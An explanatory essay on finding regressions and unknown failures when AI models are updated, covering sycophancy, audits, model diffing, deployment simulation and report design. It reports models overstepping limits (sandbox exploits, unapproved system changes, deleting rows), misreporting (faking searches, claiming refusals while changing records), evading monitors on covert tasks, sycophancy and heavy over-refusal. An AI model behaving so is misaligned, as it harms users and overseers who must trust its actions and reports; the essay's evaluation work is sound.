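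In the other incident, an outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had exploited a weakness in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. This looked like a new failure until the partner investigated and found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. If a team saves its transcripts, it can search the baseline run for a failure it has only just learned to recognise.

The reviewer also needs to see more than the finished report. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many of its internal discussions and asked whether a draft of the alignment chapter was a fair summary. The model judged the draft accurate but noted omissions, including two observations related to the sandbox incident and some known gaps in the tests. An AI model from the same company is hardly an independent reviewer, but a human who had read only the draft could not have noticed those omissions. Outside testers can also catch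 problems that internal evaluations miss, as Anthropic acknowledges they did with several recent incidents.

### Verdicts that rest on earlier verdicts

Full safety assessments are expensive, and a developer that releases a model every few weeks has good reason not to repeat them in full each time. Anthropic says it may skip demanding studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable for a single model that is clearly weaker than one the company has already tested thoroughly, but small declines can add up over several releases. If each model only has to be within 1 point of the one before, the tenth could be 10 points worse than the last model that anyone fully assessed.

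A verdict that relies on an earlier one can also lose its support when the earlier one changes. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) argues that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties and is no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. In August, after the disclosure of incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Any verdict that relied on the earlier assessment then needed review, even though the models hadn't changed.

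For alignment risk, Anthropic's cards list only what has changed since the most recent risk report, a broader assessment of all its models. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic still judged the claim not significantly weaker, partly because it now uses a stronger monitor. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time against the old monitor, while Mythos 5.1 succeeded against the new one 22% of the time with thinking off and 13.9% with it on.

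These comparisons have different baselines. The first compares the models alone and shows a clear increase in covert ability. The second compares each model combined with the monitoring in use at the time. This is closer to the actual risk, and the results are mixed. A developer that switched between the two comparisons from one release to the next could nearly always choose one that supported the existing verdict.

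Mowshowitz likes the format but fears that the company will rely on the same arguments for too long by dismissing each small change. In the Mythos 5.2 card, some of the same claims became weaker again, but the conclusions stayed the same. Mowshowitz mostly agrees with those conclusions for now and accepts that frequent releases leave little alternative. One safeguard would be to compare every lightly tested model with the last fully assessed one, and to require a new full assessment when the total change exceeds a preset limit. The developer could still skip most of the testing, and small losses could no longer add up unnoticed on the measures it tracks.

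## How can failures be found that no existing test covers?

Changing the baseline doesn't reveal failures in behaviour that the suite doesn't test. A model could pass all 1,000 items in the invented suite and still do something harmful that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an account of a serious problem that their tests missed.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

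On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

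Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model's maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. It had also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one. These results generally looked good. Nothing in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the test results and released it.

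The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had added the same kind of ratings to the update's training. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will also do well in the test. OpenAI had also tested the update's changes individually, and each had looked beneficial, but it suspects that together they caused the problem.

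OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model, while the other changes could help with faults nobody has named yet, because a tester can report that something feels wrong without a test for it.

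### Three bugs in the servers running Claude

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. The share was 0.8% at first and reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
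- From August 25, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- A change deployed at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that could remove the most probable token from the model's choices. An earlier workaround had been hiding the bug, and Anthropic had removed it in the belief that the cause was fixed.

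Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics didn't detect the decline, partly because, according to Anthropic, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a faulty line of code, reads the error message and corrects the line will still pass the test item. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

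A suite could miss the routing bug partly because the bug may cause too few extra failures to detect. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, about 8 of the invented suite's 1,000 items will be affected. Even if all 8 fail as a result, the score falls by 0.8 points, less than the 1.3 points the suite can reliably detect. At 16%, 160 items would be affected, but a 5-point rise in their failure rate would again add only 8 failures. Some users had a much worse experience than average because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

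Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters. These changes did not prevent a similar miss seven months later, when its evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems with Claude Code.

### One model probes another

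An automated audit replaces fixed prompts with conversations that another model makes up as it goes along. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces a free tool for this, which works in four steps:

1. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, called a seed instruction. In one, the auditor has to play a patient who believes that their doctor is poisoning them.
2. The auditor, a language model, plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model calls. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.
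3. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, and cites the passages that support its scores.
4. Researchers read the transcripts that look most worrying and revise the instructions.

Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. This gave 555 transcripts for each tested model. The audits brought out deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. Some models, acting as agents in fictional organisations, also tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. When researchers varied the scenarios, models sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

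The absolute scores mean little because they depend on the choice of scenarios, but Anthropic considers the differences between models informative. A team could therefore run the same seeds, auditor and judge on an old and a new version of a model, then read the transcripts for any scale on which the new version scores worse. There was slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family, so using more than one judge would be sensible.

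Audits still depend heavily on what researchers think of, because Anthropic found that models were not very good at inventing scenarios and worked best with specific instructions. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a different auditor, an agent given only a general instruction to look for worrying behaviour. The agent investigated each of six models 50 times, for about half an hour each time. Its main findings were ways to get harmful information through role-play, fiction or supposedly educational questions, and testers already knew about all of them.

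The library of scenarios has since grown. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, has more than 170.

### Listing the differences between two versions

Model diffing looks for any systematic difference between two models, without a list of behaviours to check. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a method that needs only the models' answers. They gathered both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". A judge then checked the hypotheses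 on 500 other prompts.

The method found undocumented changes in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers confirmed by direct count that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Most users would consider the extra tables harmless, but they could break software that expects plain text.

The researchers also tested the method on two models trained to show a particular behaviour. One had learned to give risky financial advice, and the method correctly identified its advice as harmful. The harmful advice appeared in only 17 of 500 test prompts (3.4%), compared with 11.4% for the extra tables in Gemini. A team reviewing the most frequent differences first would therefore have seen the table formatting before the harmful advice.

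The other model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. The method missed this completely, and so did a second method, which passes the answers through another model and compares patterns in that model's internal activity. The assumption never appeared in the answers because few of the prompts gave the model a chance to express it. The second method also failed to report that the model trained on financial advice wrote answers about one-seventh as long as before.

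Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the tested model's internal activity might have revealed the hidden assumption. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces inside it that researchers can use to identify the subject.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a more general method, from a paper by Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026). The method breaks two models' internal activity into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and separates those the models share from those only one has. To check what a feature does, the researchers strengthen or suppress it and see how the answers change. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist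 Party. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The method found this feature in all five attempts.

A single comparison can return thousands of features, few of which matter for safety. At five minutes each, checking 2,000 of them would take 167 hours. The tool might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, as Anthropic suggests, but the published tests compared small models from different developers, not two versions of a large one. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which most outside testers don't have.

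### Searching real conversations

Users bring up situations that test writers don't think of. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), model judges searched ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse and assessed whether the model had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. In one, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro, and the model's code deleted entire rows without asking first or making a backup. The judges also found known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told what to look for.

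This search can begin only after users have encountered the problem. It is also poorly suited to finding a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which many users enjoyed.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's method for using real conversations to test a model before release. The researchers take recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The candidate model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and adds any it finds to the list of known kinds. The researchers then freeze the grading instructions for each kind, count how often it occurs, and repeat the count on real traffic after release.

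They applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models. In a retrospective test, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI knows of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic it studied from this period. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% versus 5.4%), compared with at least 98.9% of items in conventional evaluations.

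The method was less reliable at predicting how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur. This table gives rates per 100,000 replies for four of the 20 kinds. The researchers finalised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the real results.

| | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lying about tools** | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| **Hateful content** | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
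| **Fabricated facts** | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| **Calculator hacking** | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent and would have given OpenAI warning of a threefold rise. The forecast for calculator hacking suggested the problem had nearly gone away, when it had tripled. Across all 20 kinds of failure, the forecasts were no better than assuming nothing would change, though they did better on the kinds whose rates changed most. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

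Outside testers usually can't get private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would behave better were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Tests built from what an application needs

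A company that builds software on somebody else's model may depend on details that the model's developer never tests. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that such a company write down what it needs as measurable rules, group its tests into slices by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and adopt an update only if every slice meets its limit. For a coding assistant, the limits might be a 95% pass rate on database code, 100% valid formatting and no security violations.

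One test of this approach used 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Code for logging users in and querying databases stayed stable, but several models failed on structured output. Opus 4.5 wrapped the requested data in an extra layer of metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and some models added explanations when asked for code only. A person could easily work around these failures, but they might break a program that expects an exact format.

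The study shows that such tests can find problems a general benchmark would miss, but not how common those problems are. The researchers collected the answers by hand through Claude's website, ran each prompt only three to five times, and chose their limits by intuition. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suggest that Anthropic had changed its servers, but identical prompts also gave varying results in their other tests, so chance is at least as likely an explanation.

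### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, mainly with automated audits. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events, when the system prompt encouraged it. The reasoning model o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better, and it was the only one of the two companies' six models that did not struggle with sycophancy.

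In its half of the exchange, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 followed their system prompts well but refused up to 70% of the questions in its tests for false statements. In one example, Opus 4 recognised an attempt to extract a password, reasoned that it must not reveal the password, and then printed it while explaining why the attempt had failed.

Outside tests add new scenarios, but they can also introduce errors. Anthropic built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the unfamiliar tool format in about 6% of transcripts. On one of OpenAI's tests, Claude appeared easier to manipulate than o3 until OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. A team that receives a surprising result from an outside tester should check for such errors before recording it as a new failure.

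The exchange seems to have mostly confirmed known problems rather than found new ones. OpenAI says that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, although some tests, such as those for whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", covered less familiar topics. Anthropic expects such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much organising, and thinks that publishing test materials may work better on a large scale.

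### How much does an empty search prove?

A search may find nothing because it covered too few conversations to include the failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of including it.

The search may also miss a failure that is there. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real replies and found no new kind of misalignment. They assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. If so, any new kind is unlikely to occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, since a failure that common would be expected 20 times in the sample. At just below that rate, a product that sends 100 million replies a day could still produce nearly 3,000 such failures daily. There is also little evidence for the assumption, because calculator hacking is the only new failure the audit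 is known to have found, and it was fairly common.

A team can measure how much its search misses by planting failures. Kempf and colleagues did this using models with known behaviours, and their method found one of the two behaviours. If a team's search finds only half of the planted failures, finding none in a real update is weak evidence that the update has no new failures.

### Turning a discovery into a permanent item

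Once a search has found a failure, the team should add it to the suite so that later runs test for it. Suppose that an audit of the invented suite's candidate model turns up a booking agent that promises angry customers refunds they aren't owed. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Rerun the conversation several times on the candidate to see how often the failure recurs.
2. Save everything the model received, including the system prompt and the output of any tools, so that other models can get the same input.
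3. Write a scoring rule and check it against answers that people have marked, including good ones.
4. Run the old model on the item, as many times as the candidate and under the same settings.
5. Add the item and a few variations to the suite, with both models' results.

The fourth step is easy to skip. Without it, the baseline run has no result for the item, so the report will list the item as a new failure whether or not the update caused the problem. Suppose the candidate fails 7 of 10 fresh runs. If the old model fails 6 of 10, customers have probably been getting false promises for months, and going back to the old model would hardly help. If the old model fails none, the update very probably caused the failures.

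Even this comparison can favour the old model, because the auditor adapted its questions to the candidate's answers until something went wrong. The old model might fail after a slightly different conversation. OpenAI gives a similar warning about some of its tests in the exchange, because they used prompts that people had developed against particular models. The team should therefore also have the auditor start a new conversation with the old model from the same seed instruction. If the failure came from replayed conversations, both models should answer in the same simulation, because the original replies came from the real product and may differ for that reason alone.

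Test items made from real failures seem to be useful beyond the cases they came from. OpenAI paused internal use of a model for long-running tasks after several incidents, then wrote tests based on the failures it had observed. It reported that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. A developer can still fix the exact conversation in a test without fixing the underlying problem, so it helps to withhold some variations of the test from the people making the fix.

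## How can a report stay short without hiding new failures?

A reviewer may never see a failure, even when a model fails the exact test that a team added to catch it. Software between the log and the reviewer determines which results count as changes and which changes to display. Besides slow drift and wrongly merged failures, there are six common ways a failure can be left out at this stage. Each has a remedy, but most remedies add entries to the report, so a team should estimate how many entries a remedy would add before adopting it.

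### Known failures that get worse

A severity score lets software detect when a known failure gets worse, which comparing passes and fails can't do. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, computed severity without a model judge. Agents worked on customer service and IT tasks in a simulated company. After each run, a program compared the company's database with its state before the run and listed every change that the task didn't authorise. Recoverable changes to minor details counted as low severity and corrupted workflows as medium. Sent emails, deleted records and modified contracts counted as high. A run's severity was that of its worst change, so trivial changes couldn't lower the score of a run that also deleted a record.

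A database check alone would not distinguish the booking agent's two failures, because neither run leaves a booking in the database. The software would also have to compare the database with what the agent told the customer. Khurdi's program makes this kind of comparison for refusals. If an agent says it refused a request but changes the records anyway, the program counts the run as damage and flags it. One model family did this, and a grader that read only the transcripts would have marked those runs as safe refusals.

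A failure can also become more frequent. In one of Khurdi's tasks, a user asks the agent to move a system change forward, but the required board hasn't approved it. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved it forward anyway in 1 of 16 runs, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 12 of 16. If a team had recorded this as a known failure of the first model and then switched to the second, a report without failure rates would label the failure unchanged each time it recurred.

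Measuring the failure rate of all 48 known failures in the invented suite, with ten runs per failure on each version, would take 960 runs and cost $4,800 to $14,400 at Bhardwaj's prices for complex agents. Comparing severity in the runs the team already has, and measuring rates only for the severe failures, is cheaper. This adds few entries to the report. If a model judge wrongly marks 5% of cases as worse, 48 known failures will produce about two false entries.

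### Items with no result

Some tools identify fixes by looking for old failures that are missing from the new run. An item that crashed, or that nobody ran, is missing too. Suppose that 4 of the 12 apparent fixes in the invented suite had timed out because the model's server stopped responding. That leaves 8 fixes and 14 negative flips, and McNemar's test gives

$$p = \sum_{k=14}^{22} \binom{22}{k} \frac{1}{2^{22}} \approx 0.14$$

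instead of 0.42. On the 996 items with a result in both runs, the score falls by 0.6 points instead of 0.2. The evidence is still too weak to show a decline, but if 7 of the 12 had timed out, p would be 0.03. Counting those timeouts as fixes would have hidden a significant drop.

Missing results are common in tests of agents. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Roughly 27% of the trials they collected ended in an infrastructure failure, such as a crashed sandbox or an interrupted connection to the model, and they excluded these from their analysis of why agents fail. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, lists its missing results by cause. It had 768 scored runs and 349 that ended without a usable score, 215 of them because the connection to the model kept failing.

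When the agent itself runs out of time, the team shouldn't exclude the item. More than half of the failed trials on the repaired version of Terminal-Bench were agent timeouts. The benchmark grades whatever the agent has finished by then, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts pass. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer systems, gives a zero to any attempt in which the agent damages its environment so badly that the checker can't run. This prevents an agent from earning a second try by breaking the test.

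It isn't obvious how a safety test should count a missing answer. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, counts three empty responses as safe refusals. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026) reports that 24 of 900 requests failed because of a provider's rate limit, and it gives each of them a safety score of 0. A bad connection could therefore make a model look safer under the first rule and more dangerous under the second.

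Inspect leaves such items out of the score. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives the example of four items: one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one verdict that the software couldn't read. The accuracy is one half, because only the first two count. Inspect records the number of unscored items, but that count can omit a missing result when the software averages repeats. Suppose an item passes one of two repeats in the baseline run, for a score of 0.5. In the candidate run, it passes the first repeat, and the model judge gives no readable verdict on the second. By default, the item scores 1.0 and counts as fully scored, so it appears to have improved.

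Errors can also disappear inside the test software. Khurdi found 76 places in 22 files where the code could catch, retry or drop an error. Of these, 24 left no trace in the results, though many were harmless. One piece of code repeated a whole run up to five times after any error and kept only the last attempt. Another would have skipped a check if somebody had mistyped a server's name, which could have turned a failure into a pass. A broken checker can also hide failures. On one Terminal-Bench task, a faulty build left the checker with nothing to compare answers against, so it accepted some wrong ones. After the repair, the average pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. In a report that didn't mention the repair, the drop would look like a series of negative flips.

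A team can avoid this by starting from the list of planned items and requiring each one to appear somewhere in the report. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents fail, reports its coverage, the share of planned runs that were scored (2,062 of 2,073, or 99.47%, in its additional experiments). A team can also give the range of possible scores. In the invented suite, the score would be 93.4% if the four unscored items all failed and 93.8% if they all passed. Khurdi gives a similar upper limit for damage. DeepSeek V3.2 had no recorded damage in 16 runs of one task, but 6 of those runs ended in errors, so the limit is 6 in 16.

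In the invented suite, this adds four entries. If 27% of the items had no result, it would add 270, and the report should then group them by cause. A run with that many gaps is a poor basis for any comparison. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* suggests a setting that fails an evaluation if more than 10% of its items have errors. Rerunning the missing items fills the gaps, but UK AISI warns that this can distort the results. If a bug in the agent affects only certain inputs, those inputs get extra chances to pass. *Accelerate Bench* guards against a related problem by choosing which runs to count by their completion time and status, never by their scores.

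### Suppressions that cover too much

A suppression is a recorded decision not to show a finding, or a whole class of findings, in later reports. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of rules for detecting attacks on computers, explains why security teams add so many. When a harmless program keeps setting off a rule, the maintainer can rarely remove the program. Rewriting the rule takes a lot of work and is often impossible, lowering its severity leaves just as many alerts, and deleting it removes all its protection. Adding an exception for that program takes little work and leaves the rest of the rule in place, but the exception also covers whatever the program does later. One rule in the study is meant to detect theft of passwords from a computer's memory. After an edit, it no longer raised an alert when a particular Windows program read that memory.

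An evaluation team can also shorten its report at the risk of hiding new failures. Suppose it suppresses all refusals on its medical questions because the model is right to refuse three of them. If a later version starts refusing questions about first aid, the suppression will hide those failures.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, followed 1,537 suppressions through the histories of open-source Python projects to see how many later hid more warnings than before. Fifty-nine did, and together they hid at least 184 additional warnings. One, near the top of a file, first hid three warnings about one attribute. It later hid 56 more, all about a different attribute and more than 250 lines further down. On average, 231 days passed between the suppression and the extra warnings, and in 36 of the 59 cases different people made the two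 edits.

Broad suppressions caused most of the problems. Of the 59, 34 covered a whole file and only 4 covered a single line. In the newest code of the ten projects studied, by contrast, 104 of 1,873 suppressions covered a whole file and 1,027 covered a single line.

A team can tie each suppression to one item and one type of failure, and record how many failures it initially hides. If that number rises, the report should list the extra failures, which adds very little to its length. Hu and colleagues' automatic check for rising numbers flagged 63 cases, and only 4 were false alarms. However, the check misses a new warning that replaces an old one, because the number stays the same.

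Matching on more details would catch some of those replacements, but it would also repeat more alerts. PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026) describes a commercial scanner that compares the file's name, the rule, the message, the line with the problem and the lines before and after it. If a developer edits any of the three lines, the warning comes back, even if the edit has nothing to do with the problem. However, the scanner ignores digits in the message, so a changed number there doesn't bring the warning back by itself. An evaluation team should be careful about copying that feature, because if an agent overpays a supplier by $5 in one run and by $900 in the next, the two messages will match.

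The report should also give the number of suppressed failures. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes an AI code scanner whose reports show neither the suppressions nor a count of what they hide, so readers can't tell a clean project from a heavily suppressed one.

### Suppressions that outlast their reason

Just over half of the suppressions in the newest code (952 of 1,873) no longer hid anything. Sometimes a developer had fixed the problem but left the suppression in place, and sometimes the scanner's makers had renamed the rule. These leftovers can later hide new warnings. Of the 59 suppressions that hid extra warnings, six had previously hidden nothing for a time. Some leftovers also last for years, and in August 2023 one project still had suppressions from April 2015.

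Deleting an unused suppression from a scanner adds no alerts. In AI evaluations, an item can pass once by chance, so a team should wait until a suppression has gone unused for several runs before deleting it.

Other suppressions still hide something, and whether they should expire depends on why someone added them. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) searched 1,425 Java projects for suppressions of warnings from two related scanners. They classified by hand a sample of 368 entries from configuration files and a sample of 340 annotations in the code.

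| Reason for the suppression | Configuration files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| **False positive:** the scanner was wrong | 5% | 4% |
| **Technical debt:** the warning was correct, but developers put off the fix | 27% | 34% |
| **Unactionable:** the code needed no change | 68% | 61% |

The share of false positives is low partly because the researchers defined them narrowly. The largest group of "unactionable" warnings (40% of the first sample and 34% of the second) rested on an assumption that didn't hold for the code being checked, and many developers would call those false positives too. Hu and colleagues used different categories and classified 34% of the reasons they found as false positives.

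The technical debt row matters most here because those warnings were correct. The equivalent in an evaluation is a real failure that the team plans to fix next month. A suppression for such a failure should name an owner and expire on a set date, so that the failure returns to the report if nobody has fixed it. Hu and colleagues suggest that scanners bring back suppressed warnings after a certain time. With 30 suppressions that each last 90 days, two or three would come up for review each week.

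Many of the other reasons for suppressing a failure are reasons to change the suite instead. The team should correct an answer key that is wrong and remove an item that tests something the product isn't meant to do.

### What two scanners hide by default

A baseline can work like one large suppression. JetBrains' *Baseline* explains that the company's scanner Qodana, by default, adds every problem from a project's first analysis to a baseline. From the second analysis on, Qodana labels those problems "unchanged", although perhaps nobody has read them. PVS-Studio can also suppress everything from the first run, but it lets a team keep that first batch separate from later suppressions because people usually haven't examined it carefully. An evaluation team could likewise mark which of the first run's 60 failures somebody has read, and not treat the rest as settled.

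Evaluation teams should keep labeling a problem "new" in every report until somebody adds it to the baseline, as Qodana does. In OASIS's example of nightly scans, the label lasted only one night.

By default, Qodana leaves absent problems, those in the baseline that the current analysis didn't find, out of its reports. This doesn't suit evaluations, where a failure may be absent only because the item crashed, so an evaluation report should always list items whose earlier failures are absent. PVS-Studio also leaves suppressed warnings out of new reports, but it can count them or display them crossed out among the others.

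### A severe failure behind a passing verdict

The invented suite has 14 negative flips and 12 fixes, which is not a significant decline. This would be true even if one of the 14 flips happened because an agent deleted a customer's records, since every item changes the score by 0.1 points regardless of what it tests.

Sometimes the item itself passes despite a failure. In Khurdi's task with the unapproved system change, the agent also has a legitimate request to carry out, and the checks for task success can pass even if it makes the forbidden change. DeepSeek V3.2 passed those checks in all 32 runs but made the change in 4 of them, so a suite that recorded only task success would give it a perfect score. GPT-OSS 120B passed in 30 of 32 runs and made the change in 12.

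Severe failures therefore need a rule of their own that ignores the overall score. A team might decide to reject every candidate with a severe negative flip, but this would stop many updates that had changed nothing. Suppose that 100 items test for severe harm, and that the model fails each of them 1% of the time both before and after the update. The chance of at least one negative flip among them is

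$$1 - (1 - 0.99 \times 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

In these cases the model really did give the harmful response, but it would be a mistake to blame the update. After a severe flip, the team should therefore hold the release until somebody has read the response and the team has rerun the item on both versions. If the old version fails just as often, the team has to decide whether either version is safe enough to use.

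### Lists that stop at a limit

GitHub rejects a file with more than 25,000 results from one scan. Otherwise, it includes only the top 5,000, ranked by severity. This ranking can remove the entries that a reader looking for changes needs, though it makes sense for a full list of problems. If a scan finds 5,000 old high-severity problems and 600 medium-severity ones, 20 of which are new, none of the 20 will appear.

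A limit can also make an old problem look fixed when it isn't. If more severe problems push it off the end of the list, any tool that compares the old and new lists will count it as fixed. GitHub advises users who exceed its limits to switch off the noisiest rules, but this can also hide new problems because it suppresses whole classes of findings.

A report may also shorten the text of each entry. GitHub displays only the first sentence of an alert's message when space is limited. A report that shows only the first few lines of each model response could leave out the harmful part of a long answer.

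If a report must limit how many failures it lists, it should put new failures before old ones, sort each group by severity, and cut from the end. It should also give the total above the list, for example "50 of 214 shown", which adds one line and no alerts.

### A report for the invented suite

A report that combines these remedies could use the groups below, in this order. Nobody has tested the whole design. There is evidence for some of its parts, much of it from security scanning, but the order is a judgement about what reviewers most need to see. Suppose the team has rerun all 14 negative flips on both versions, and 3 of them showed a clear difference.

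| Group | Items | What the reviewer sees | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed negative flips** | 3, one of them severe | Both versions' responses and the rerun results, with the severe flip first | The severe flip blocks it; somebody has to accept or fix the other two |
| **Known failures that became worse** | 1 | The old and new responses side by side | Blocks it if the failure is now severe; otherwise somebody has to accept or fix it |
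| **Items not scored** | 4 | The cause and the result in the baseline run | Waits for reruns |
| **Unconfirmed negative flips** | 11 | The new response and the reruns so far | Waits for more reruns |
| **Fixes** | 8 | One line each | None |
| **Unchanged known failures** | 47 | A count, their age and a link to the full list | None, unless they break an absolute limit |

The six groups add up to 74, the number of items that failed in at least one of the two original runs. The other 926 passed both times. Above the table, the report should give the coverage (996 of 1,000 items scored), the range of possible scores (93.4% to 93.8%, compared with 94.0% before) and the number of suppressed failures.

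The first four groups contain 19 entries, which take 95 minutes to read at five minutes each. Reading all 62 failures would take more than five hours, and reading only the 14 negative flips would take 70 minutes. In the extra 25 minutes, the reviewer also reads about the known failure that became worse and the four items without a result.

The 11 unconfirmed flips are the hardest to handle. They may be real changes, since ten reruns of each version can miss even a large one, but a team that waited for certainty about every flip might never release anything. The team can set a maximum number of reruns in advance, say 20 per version, and release the candidate if the remaining flips are mild. Those items should keep the label "unconfirmed" until somebody resolves them, even if the candidate becomes the rolling baseline, just as new problems stay new in Qodana.

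Some of the eight fixes may also be due to chance. In the pool of models that Khurdi used to develop the benchmark, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time on tasks where the model sometimes did damage. Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved system change in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a team would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A severe known failure should therefore stay on the team's list until the model has passed that task many times, even if the report shows the latest result as a fix.

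The reviewer needs to know how old the oldest of the 47 unchanged failures is and how many of them are severe. If the number of unchanged failures grows with every release, or the oldest is two years old, the team has probably stopped fixing known failures.

### Sorting the results

Software can assign most items to these groups with a short procedure:

1. Start from the list of planned items. If an item is new, run the old version on it too. If an item still lacks a verdict from either version, put it under "not scored" and record the cause.
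2. If an item passed in the baseline run and fails now, rerun it on both versions. Call the flip confirmed if the difference passes a statistical limit chosen in advance, and unconfirmed if it doesn't. If the failure is severe, have somebody read the response without waiting for the reruns.
3. If an item failed in both runs, compare the type and severity of the two failures, and their frequency if there are enough repeats. If the new failure seems worse, have somebody confirm this and move it to the second group.
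4. If an item failed in the baseline run and passes now, list it as a fix.
5. Count the remaining failures as unchanged. Apply suppressions only to this group, and give the number they hide.
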